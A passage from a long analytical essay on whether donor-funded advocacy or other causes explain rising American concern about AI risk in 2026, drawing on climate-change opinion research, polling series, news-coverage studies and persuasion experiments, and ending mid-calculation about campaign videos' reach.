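Those who raised the warning and their critics both used the news to spread claims they already held. Coxon's fear comes from Bostrom's book and the older arguments behind it, and in November 2025 Sacks had accused donors of manufacturing the concern.

There is much better evidence that Coxon believed what he said than that his attackers did, because he gave up something valuable and most of them risked nothing by posting. They may still have been sincere. An investor in AI companies may honestly think that regulation would be a disaster, just as a safety group's employee may honestly fear extinction. Stewartson and others without known ties presumably posted what they thought. Goertzel attacked the planning but accepted that Coxon's fear was real, which a hired critic would have had little reason to do.

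The evidence about payment is incomplete on both sides. Donors had funded many of the people around Coxon, and may have funded Coxon in 2022, but nobody has shown that anyone paid for the thread. Companies and investors had funded several of the groups in Johnston's study, but he didn't show that anyone paid for a particular post. People who treat Coxon's connections as proof of a plot should draw the same conclusion about Leading the Future, and people who find Johnston's map convincing should take the DEY. report seriously. The evidence so far suggests that both networks gave organised help to people who mostly had their own reasons for speaking.

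The effects are harder to compare. Coxon's thread brought the risk of extinction to television and before Congress within two days, and two prominent rivals of Anthropic endorsed slower development by the end of the week. Johnston believes the backlash was working "in many ways", and cites the White House's posts. But the administration had resisted a slowdown before September, so those posts may show that it agreed with the backlash, not that the backlash influenced it.

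Under the threshold model, endorsements on each side could have changed how risky it was for others to speak. Before 8 September, an Anthropic employee who wrote that AI might kill everyone risked looking disloyal or odd. After Hubinger had done it and kept his job, the next employee risked less. Once the president had called the warnings a hoax, a Republican who privately thought they were nonsense risked less by mocking them, and one who shared Cruz's fear risked more by admitting it. Some later posts on each side would then reflect what had become safe to say, so counting them is a poor way to find out how many people had changed their minds.

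## How concern about climate change spread, and what funded campaigns did to it

It is too early to know how many people changed their minds about AI risk in September 2026. Climate change has been a political issue for almost four decades, long enough for researchers to collect hundreds of polls and tens of thousands of campaign texts. Donors have paid people to spread alarm about it, and companies have paid people to reduce that alarm. This makes it the best available test of how money affects public concern about a danger, though it is a poor match for AI in some respects.

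### From Arrhenius to the IPCC

Scientists had the idea that carbon dioxide emissions could warm the planet long before anyone worried about it. John Tyndall discovered in 1859 that some gases block infrared radiation, according to Live Science's *The History of Climate Change Science*. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first calculation of how much people might warm the planet by adding carbon dioxide to the air. A few magazines mentioned the theory, but scientists who knew of it found it implausible, the historian Spencer Weart writes in the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026). Arrhenius looked forward to "more equable and better climates".

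Guy Callendar, an engineer and amateur meteorologist, revived the theory in 1938 with sketchy evidence that the Northern Hemisphere was already warming. He later recalled that nearly every climate expert rejected his argument. He too welcomed the warming, because it would delay the next ice age. Like Turing and Good, neither man was campaigning against what he predicted. Callendar revived the theory 42 years after it was proposed, a little longer than Good's idea of an intelligence explosion took to find an audience.

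Public attitudes then reversed in barely a decade. The American Institute of Physics history attributes this to news of smog that killed several thousand Londoners, attempts to make rain by seeding clouds, and nuclear test fallout that could travel round the world on the wind, rather than to research on global warming. After that, it no longer sounded absurd that people could damage the whole planet's climate. When pollsters asked decades later what changes the climate, many people still thought of spaceship launches and nuclear explosions before they thought of factories. ChatGPT may have done something similar for AI risk, by making capable machines familiar before most people had heard any argument about controlling them.

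Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, and within a few years he could show that it was rising. People who disagreed about the consequences could still accept his readings, which made them useful. Weart (1997) calls the shift in scientific opinion about warming by the early 1960s largely "a matter of luck", a by-product of work on other questions. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. By then most scientists expected warming, but they thought it wouldn't become evident until around 2000.

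The public became fully aware of the problem in the hot summer of 1988, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025). That June, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the warming was not a natural fluctuation. Nine years earlier, when there was no heatwave, Charney's panel had given much the same warning.

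Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the same year to assess the research. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in the early 1990s that an epistemic community has most influence when officials face a technical problem they don't understand and need experts to explain what is at stake. Climate scientists fit this description well. They shared methods and data, so they could settle many of their own disputes, and officials depended on them to interpret the results. But governments kept considerable control, since their delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. After 1988 people also argued increasingly about the cost of cutting emissions, a subject on which climate scientists had no special authority.

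### The campaign to create doubt

Companies and conservative groups responded with a counter-movement, meaning organised opposition to a movement, often funded by the interests that movement threatens. *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a literature review, traces the counter-movement to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century.

The best-known account is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the science historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a decades-long campaign of misinformation with roots in the tobacco industry's defence of cigarettes. The title echoes a tobacco company's 1969 memo, which contains the sentence "Doubt is our product". Campaigners against climate action left similar documents. In 1998 a team working with the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised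 uncertainties in climate science. Such documents prove an intent to confuse people, which investigators can rarely do, but they don't show that people became confused. The evidence for Sacks's charge against AI safety donors includes no documents of this kind.

*Institutionalizing Delay*, a 2014 paper by the sociologist Robert Brulle, used tax records for 2003 to 2010 and found that 91 organisations in the counter-movement had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. Brulle could trace $64 million a year, about 7%, to foundations. Many of the organisations also worked on other subjects, so $900 million is the most they could have spent on climate change, and the true figure was probably far lower. Counting it all as spending on climate denial would be the same mistake the Bull Moose Project made in its $5.9 billion total for AI.

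For *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015), another sociologist, Justin Farrell, collected 40,785 texts on climate change that 164 such organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. He also collected what three newspapers, the American presidents and members of Congress wrote or said on the subject. He used tax records to identify which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or from the foundations of the Koch family, whose company is Koch Industries.

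Farrell then scored how closely the organisations' language resembled everyone else's. The method turns each text into a list of numbers, which in the simplest version are word counts, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists. If a press release uses "warming" twice and "uncertain" once, and a news story uses "warming", "uncertain" and "tax" once each, the lists are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The score is 3/(√5 × √3), or about 0.77. Texts with no words in common score 0, and texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1. Farrell used a more elaborate version that also accounts for which words tend to appear together.

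Over the two decades, the organisations' language became more like that of the newspapers and presidents, but not more like that of Congress. Organisations with Exxon or Koch money resembled the newspapers more than other organisations did. In Farrell's fullest model, the difference equalled about seven years of the general upward trend (3.29 points, against 0.45 a year). These organisations were also more central in the network, as they more often linked other groups through the people they shared. The amount of corporate money made no measurable difference to how central an organisation was, and richer organisations didn't resemble the news more. Farrell concludes that an organisation gained influence by entering a well-connected circle. If he is right, adding up grants to AI safety groups may be the wrong way to measure their influence.

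The scores can't show who influenced whom. A newspaper might copy a think tank, a think tank might react to the newspaper, or both might be writing about the same hearing. A story that criticised a think tank's report would also resemble the report, because it would use many of the same words. Exxon may also have picked groups that were already good at getting press coverage. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) has the same problem. Farrell argues in it that corporate money influenced the themes of polarising texts, but companies may have funded organisations whose themes they already liked.

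Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, two political scientists, doubt that much of the campaign reached ordinary people. They report in the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced* that deniers appeared in no more than 25% of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups denied the science in only 16% of their messages, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Only 8% of articles treated the two sides as equals or openly leaned towards denial. Merkley and Stecula criticize earlier researchers for often counting opposition to a particular policy as denial of the science.

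Counting appearances may understate how persuasive they were. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which introduces the essay alongside a reply by George Marshall, includes the objection that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who can't speak without caveats. Merkley and Stecula also concede that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, which matters a lot because politicians' behaviour tracks public concern more closely than anyone else's.

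### What moved public concern

The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to Gallup polls reported by The Journalist's Resource. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) tries to explain these swings. It combines 74 surveys, with 84,086 respondents, into one index of concern for every quarter from 2002 to 2010. The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, peaked at about 53 in 2007 and was below 45 by the end of 2008, according to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate* (2012), a press release from Ohio State University.

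The researchers then looked for factors that rose and fell with the index. In this kind of model, the effect attributed to a factor is how much concern changes with it when the other factors stay the same.

| Factor | How they measured it | Link with concern |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Press statements, votes and hearings in Congress | Largest |
| The economy | National output and unemployment | Second largest |
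| Media coverage | Number of stories | Significant, but coverage mostly followed party leaders and the economy |
| Advocacy | Stories in environmental and conservative magazines, and New York Times mentions of *An Inconvenient Truth* | Small, apart from the film |
| Scientific information | Journal papers, major reports and articles in popular science magazines | None for journal papers, slight for the rest |
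| Extreme weather | Droughts, hurricanes, heatwaves and floods | None |

Concern rose when Democrats in Congress called for action and fell when Republicans voted against it. These were the two strongest effects, according to a passage that The Journalist's Resource quotes from the paper. Only one piece of advocacy clearly stood out, *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary in which former vice president Al Gore explained the danger. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) says the film raised concern strongly but briefly, over the following year, and that most other advocacy had little effect.

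This is good evidence that concern and party politics moved together, but much weaker evidence that politics caused the change in concern. More than 84,000 people answered the surveys, but the index has only 36 quarterly values, which the researchers had to explain with five main factors and several others, including war deaths and the price of oil. Gore's film also came out while leading Republicans such as John McCain were calling for climate laws and the economy was growing. When several things happen together only once, no calculation can show how much each contributed. Politicians also read polls, so some may have spoken up because voters were already worried.

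The researchers counted magazine stories and mentions of a film, not money spent, so a donor can't use their results to estimate how much concern a million dollars buys.

Two of the three researchers later extended the analysis to 2013. Party leaders, advocacy and the economy still affected concern, and scientific information still didn't, but this time the weather also had an effect. The researchers warned that 52 quarters of data were too few for firm conclusions about cause, and that their fullest model probably had too many factors for so little data. Carmichael and two colleagues (2017) then examined each party's voters separately and found that extreme weather didn't raise concern among either group. The weather finding isn't reliable, because it didn't hold from one analysis to the next.

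Party leaders can also push the other party's voters away from their position. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) used nearly 200 polls to measure doubt about climate science between 1986 and 2014, and a computer analysis of news stories to measure what politicians were saying. Doubt among Republican voters tended to follow messages from Democrats. These messages were common. In their Breakthrough Institute essay, Merkley and Stecula note that Gore featured in more than half of Fox News's stories about climate change in 2007. Republican politicians appeared much less often, and during George W. Bush's presidency fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science.

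Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science gave more sceptical answers. This is stronger evidence of causation, although some respondents may have been expressing party loyalty more than their beliefs about the climate.

This result and Brulle and colleagues' finding that Democrats' statements were linked with more concern can both be right, because total concern can rise while the parties move apart. In a hypothetical group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 50 of each are worried about the climate. After a speech by a Democratic leader, 15 more Democrats start to worry and 5 Republicans stop. The total number worried rises from 100 to 110, while the gap between the parties grows from zero to 20 people. In Gallup's polls, the gap between the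 parties in the share who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 points in 2017.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives doubt climate change just because they distrust scientists, by comparing their views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Conservatives who follow the news closely are more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news makes no difference to what they think about evolution. Presumably this is because politicians argue about climate change far more often than they argue about evolution.

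None of this shows that the funded campaign had no effect. A company could pay a think tank, the think tank could persuade a senator, and the senator's votes could change what voters think. A researcher who counted deniers in newspapers would miss the company's role, and a model like Brulle's would attribute the change to the senator. The preprint *From Doubt to Distrust* takes a middle position that seems about right. It treats manufactured doubt as an incomplete explanation of the gap between the parties, and one that fits the present less and less well.

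### What climate donors got for their money

Foundations that wanted action on climate change also spent heavily. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* puts the total at probably $600 million to $1.2 billion a year. The ClimateWorks Foundation and the Energy Foundation together took in $2.24 billion from 2008 onwards, though they spent much of it outside the United States. In the late 2000s, foundations and green groups ran a tightly managed campaign for a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed a bill in 2009, but the Senate never took it up.

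Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, examined what 19 large foundations funded between 2011 and 2015. According to the summary of his work in Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, funders had treated climate change since the 1990s mainly as a market problem that could be solved by pricing carbon and shifting to renewable energy. They favoured "insider groups" that negotiated with industry over groups that organised ordinary people, and they kept to this approach after cap-and-trade failed in 2010. Grist's *We know what the Kochs want. What about major foundations?* reports that 25% of the money went to renewable energy and efficiency and only 2% to evaluating carbon capture and cleaning up natural gas.

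The funders had expected much more. *Design to Win*, an influential report that a group of foundations published in 2007, promised "a sea change that washes over the entire global economy" (quoted by Nisbet in *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, Issues in Science and Technology). Eleven years later, 29 foundations pledged another $4 billion over five years.

In *The failure of climate philanthropy*, Gunther (2018) argues that foundations never built a broad political movement, although critics had urged them to for years. Edward Maibach, who directs a research centre on climate communication, told Gunther that public support for clean energy was strong, but that too few voters felt strongly enough to be "a potent political force". People considered climate change less important than other issues. That still seems to be true, at least among Republicans. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Despite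 Trump Withdrawal, Americans Back Paris Climate Agreement* describes climate change as a peripheral issue for them, although 49% of Americans called it a critical threat in August 2024.

Americans were much less worried about climate change in 2010 than in 2007, which suggests that spending on this scale does not reliably produce public alarm. That does not mean the foundations wasted their money. They may have helped to make renewable energy cheaper, and Gunther admits that nobody can know whether a smarter strategy would have worked.

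### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has no equivalent of Keeling's measurements. Tests show what AI models can do, and companies report incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but neither tests nor reports show how close people are to losing control of AI. Later scientists could compare the range Charney's panel gave for future warming with measured temperatures, but nobody can check a researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction that way. The lack of such measurements probably matters more to experts than to the public, since new research papers had no visible effect on Americans' concern about the climate even when the measurements were excellent.

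Expert agreement is also much weaker on AI. Climate scientists mostly agreed by the end of the 1970s that the planet would warm, while AI researchers are still divided over the risk of extinction. So a company that publicises doubts about AI catastrophe isn't necessarily manufacturing them, and a journalist who quotes both sides isn't creating a false balance. The argument of *Merchants of Doubt* therefore doesn't apply to AI, regardless of who funds the sceptics. In Haas's terms, the AI safety movement has the shared values of an epistemic community and many of its habits, but officials have less reason to defer to experts who still disagree on the main question.

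Oil companies spent years disputing the danger, whereas Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. That contrast has faded as the oil industry has changed its position. ExxonMobil eventually gave money to promote a carbon tax, and Merkley and Stecula found that industry groups in the news had largely stopped denying the science. The leading AI companies resemble the oil industry at that later stage, when it accepted the problem and argued about the rules. Looking only for paid denial therefore misses much of the AI industry's influence, such as its resistance to California's liability rules.

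Ninety-two years passed between Arrhenius's calculation and Hansen's testimony, but less than four passed between the release of ChatGPT and an American president calling fear of AI a hoax. That speed makes it hard to repeat the climate studies for AI. Only about 16 quarters have passed since ChatGPT came out, less than a third of the 52 that climate researchers considered too few. Fitting a similar model to AI opinion now would produce estimates that mean very little, so experiments would be more useful.

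Gore's film raised concern about climate change for about a year. If Coxon's thread works the same way, much of its effect should have faded by the autumn of 2027. That is a guess from a single film, and new AI incidents may keep people afraid for longer.

The findings about party leaders are more likely to apply to AI, because they depend on how voters take cues from politicians, which is not specific to climate change. Republican and Democratic voters differed little on climate change before 1997. In 2026 politicians had not yet divided neatly by party over AI, and Sanders and Bannon both wanted to restrain it. If Democrats adopt the warning as their own, average concern could rise across the country even as Republican voters reject the warning. A donor who had paid for the Democrats' endorsement could then cite the higher average as a success, even though the endorsement had made it harder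 to pass a law that needs votes from both parties.

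## Whether public concern about AI follows advocacy

If donors created Americans' fear of AI, concern should have risen as donors' spending rose, and it should have risen most on the subjects they paid people to talk about. Polls allow a rough check, but they measure different things: concern (how worried people are), salience (how important they consider an issue compared with others), and support for policy (whether they want the government to act).

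People can be very worried about AI and still vote on other issues, such as the price of food. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Over nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not rank AI that highly. It's hard to believe that they all meant their answer as an ordinary prediction.

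### Concern rose in 2023 and then stopped rising

The best long series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The percentages below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

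| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | ChatGPT comes out about two weeks earlier |
| Summer 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | Leike's resignation from OpenAI |
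| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | Coefficient Giving's AI spending grows |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | Sponsored videos, the Yudkowsky and Soares book, data-centre disputes |

Almost all of the increase came in about eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's wording was slightly different in 2021. The 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. But concern was nearly the same in 2021 and 2022, so the wording change probably didn't cause the later jump.

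We can't tell from the dates what raised public concern. In those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT and also heard Hinton and the organisers of two open letters warn about AI. The letters were partly a reaction to the products, so we can't imagine the same letters without them. It's easier to imagine the products without the letters, and ChatGPT might have worried people about jobs and cheating whatever Hinton said. A comparison with a country where people used ChatGPT but newspapers ignored the warnings would help settle this, but the warnings made news around the world.

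The following three years are more informative. Concern went from 51% to 50% to 52%, essentially flat given the last survey's margin of error of 1.8 points. During this period, campaigners also turned to the general public. Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025 and expected a much larger increase in 2026. If promotion were the main cause of Americans' unease, it would be odd for that unease to stop growing just as promotion increased.

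One reasonable objection is that Pew's question has only three answers, so a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Another is that the people most easily worried may already have been worried.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University partly avoid this problem, because they ask about AI's overall effect. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in May 2026, according to Semafor. During the two years of improvement, donors were spending more to warn about AI. Attitudes then worsened at the same time as campaigns, data-centre disputes and better AI models arrived. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026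 a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and that pace could worry people without any campaign.

Some of the increase in concern appears in answers to questions that don't mention catastrophe. Since 2020, Research!America has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's "tremendous potential" to improve life and one about significant risks, with job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse as examples. Over time, more people in every age group chose the risks.

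Because surveys differ in their details, Roser compared five of them, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, where many people chose a middle option, only 9% gave a positive answer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. Roser included only pollsters who picked people at random, because polls that anyone can join are sometimes very wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew got 3% when it put the question to a random sample.

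### Salience moved later

AI became more important to voters some time after it began to worry them. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that uses online panels, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Pew's measure of concern barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026. So people seem to have given more weight to a worry that many already had, as successful agenda-setting would lead them to do.

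It is less clear who set the agenda. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose's respondents saw AI as an economic risk, and that AI mattered more to them than guns, climate change or abortion. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found in July that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 14% were more excited, although voters most often chose threats to democracy as their top issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the day after Coxon resigned in September that worries about data centres, electricity bills and jobs had already made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. The resignation therefore can't have started AI's rise as a political issue, though it may have added to it.

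In November's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This isn't comparable with the 6% who put AI in their top two issues in June, because voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major.

Even if campaign dates matched shifts in the polls perfectly, that would not show which influenced the other, because donors may fund campaigns when people are already becoming angry.

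### Almost everyone wants regulation

More people support regulating AI than pay attention to the subject. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September comes closest to the safety movement's own demands. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

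Few people would say they want AI out of human control, so it is easy to agree that keeping it under human control is important. But respondents weren't just agreeing with everything. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

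About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep control of AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running day and night. A voter like him may support the same law as someone who fears extinction. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters want new rules for AI. That finding is also poor evidence of which danger they have in mind.

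### What changed after the resignation

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI is developing too fast. In February, 63% said yes, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71% said yes to YouGov (2026). After Coxon's announcement, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters agreed, and two weeks after that AP-NORC found that 64% of adults did.

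Depending on which two of these numbers are compared, the resignation seems to have frightened people, calmed them, or had no effect. The polls are hard to compare because their questions offered different answers. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Excluding them, 75% thought AI was moving too fast in February (63 out of 84), compared with 65% in AP-NORC's poll (64 out of 99). It would be a mistake to conclude from this gap that the resignation, the most widely read warning in the history of the subject, reassured people.

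A pollster's comparison with its own earlier results is better evidence. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, and *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that a larger share worried about AI's speed than before. Coxon may be partly responsible for that increase. But Park also reports sharp rises in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and schools, with young adults driving both. Coxon's thread and most of the campaigns that AI safety donors paid for were not about the environment or schools.

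In a September poll that Roser cites, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Campaigners will probably quote the combined 73% more than any other figure. Roser takes it to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That's probably true in a weak sense, but people can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. The 27% who called extinction likely in the other poll were expressing a much stronger belief.

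YouGov also found that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. The difference between 41% and 73% may come from events or from the wording, and there's no way to tell how much each contributed. Long-running surveys about AI are rare. Our World in Data (2026) highlights two from YouGov that began early enough to show trends, but one is about people's jobs and the other is about whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Many people also don't have settled views. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that when "not sure" is an option, the share of people who choose it reaches the low 20s in percent on some AI questions.

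The clearest change by the autumn was a wider gap between the parties. In late May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. The two polls are again from different pollsters, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a large gap ten days after the resignation, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

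This partisan gap is roughly what one would expect from research on climate opinion after a Republican president called the fears a hoax. But the gap had opened earlier. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

### Comparing countries

Comparing more countries makes Sacks's claim that donors are to blame for the difference between Chinese and American attitudes to AI less convincing. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found Americans among the more pessimistic, with 35% viewing AI's current effect on American society negatively and 10% viewing it positively.

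AI safety donors have put much of their money into groups in the United States and Britain. If that money explained national attitudes, those two countries should stand out from other rich countries. Instead, nervousness about AI is common across whole regions, most of which have seen far less of this advocacy. The comparison is imperfect, because Europeans read American news and Hinton's warnings reached other countries without donors spending money there, but it gives Sacks little support.

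Wealth seems to matter more. People in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tend to be more fearful about the future. Gallup found this pattern in its own international survey and calls it the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Perhaps people with comfortable office jobs have more to lose, or people in fast-growing economies are used to new technology making their lives better.

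Americans who use AI heavily are less pessimistic about it than those who use it lightly or not at all. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the country. Among heavy users, 34% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one, compared with 47% and 15% among light users and 46% and 11% among people who didn't use AI. People who dislike AI presumably avoid it, so these numbers don't prove that using AI reassures people, but they make it hard to argue that familiarity alone explains why people in the West are worried about AI.

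A better test would compare countries with similar wealth, population age and AI use, some where advocacy groups campaigned heavily and some where they didn't. It would need polls from before and after the campaigns.

### How much of the news is about extinction

Advocates can also influence people through the press, so it matters what the press covers. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected online news about AI from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model's sorting of 300 examples agreed well with the researchers' own. The final set contained 12,385 articles, many of which fell into more than one category.

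| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Lost jobs and inequality belong in the first column. Extinction belongs in a separate category for unsafe or failing AI systems, which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares. That category also includes chatbots that make mistakes or have weak safeguards, so extinction must have appeared in well under a fifth of the American articles. The United States has much more funded advocacy than Israel but did not have more coverage of this kind.

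When right-wing American outlets wrote about unsafe AI, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots. Right-wing outlets also covered malicious use the most, in 43.1% of their articles, often meaning the use of AI to promote left-wing ideas. If donors with ties to the Democrats were steering coverage of extinction, it's strange that such coverage was more typical of the right-wing press.

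Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. This gap matters here because some of the outlets where Tarbell's fellows work charge readers. The articles also stop two years before Coxon resigned, and the balance has probably changed since.

Newspapers were also writing about loss of control before donors spent much on it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes a study by Fast and Horvitz that found growing concern about losing control of AI over 30 years of New York Times coverage. That study was published in 2017, a year after Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority.

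People also do not simply worry about whatever they read about most. Privacy and security was the second least covered category in the six countries. Yet in YouGov's survey of attitudes to technology, 83% of respondents were concerned about its effect on privacy, about twice as many as feared that it would end the human race.

### Experiments with warnings

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events happening at the same time, because researchers decide who sees the warning. The most useful are three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial, and then asked how concerned they were about each kind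 of risk.

Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them much more. This is good evidence against the claim, common among AI ethics researchers, that talk of extinction distracts people from everyday harms.

The experiment doesn't fully answer the ethics researchers, though, because many of them are complaining about what gets funding, front pages and hearings. Even if readers can worry about two things at once, stories still compete for space in a newspaper, and an experiment that shows headlines to individuals can't measure that competition. It also measures reactions just after people read something, and these may fade quickly.

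Small experiments can easily miss an effect. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, randomly gave 200 people one-sentence definitions of 16 worries about AI and another 203 people longer descriptions with examples. Both groups rated their concern from 0 to 4. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, a test that size would miss a difference of 0.2 points more often than not. An effect that small could still matter across tens of millions of people.

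Advocates also test their own material, and their results deserve more suspicion. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* is a funding appeal by campaigners who built a chatbot to argue that AI could cause extinction. The campaigners conclude that "People are convinced" from users' ratings of their conversations with it, which averaged nearly 5 on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind").

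But there's no comparison group, and the people who finish a conversation and rate it are probably more open to persuasion than those who leave. Users rated how helpful the chatbot had been, so someone who found it moderately helpful might choose 5 without changing their mind. One user who chose 0 explained that they had already been convinced. The appeal's advertising figures are easier to trust. About 5% of people who saw its longer advertisements on Reddit clicked on them, and each click cost 10 to 50 cents. Clicks show interest, though some of it may be hostile.

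### Could the videos have changed national opinion?

A rough calculation can show whether paid persuasion was large enough to explain the rise in concern. The poll question that best matches the persuasion in time is Gallup's, on whether AI does more harm than good. The share of American adults who said it does more harm rose by about 8 points between 2025 and May 2026, which is about 22 million of roughly 270 million people. Most of the big AI risk videos with known view counts had reached those counts by April 2026.

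The calculation needs these assumptions:

1. Four videos had about 19 million views between them: the SciShow episode, ControlAI's other big collaboration, Spartz's video about the Anthropic experiment and the trailer for *The AI Doc*. Assume that all other campaign videos together had about as many, which makes 40 million.
2. Half of the views came from American adults, and each of those people accounted for two views. The videos then reached 10 million American adults.
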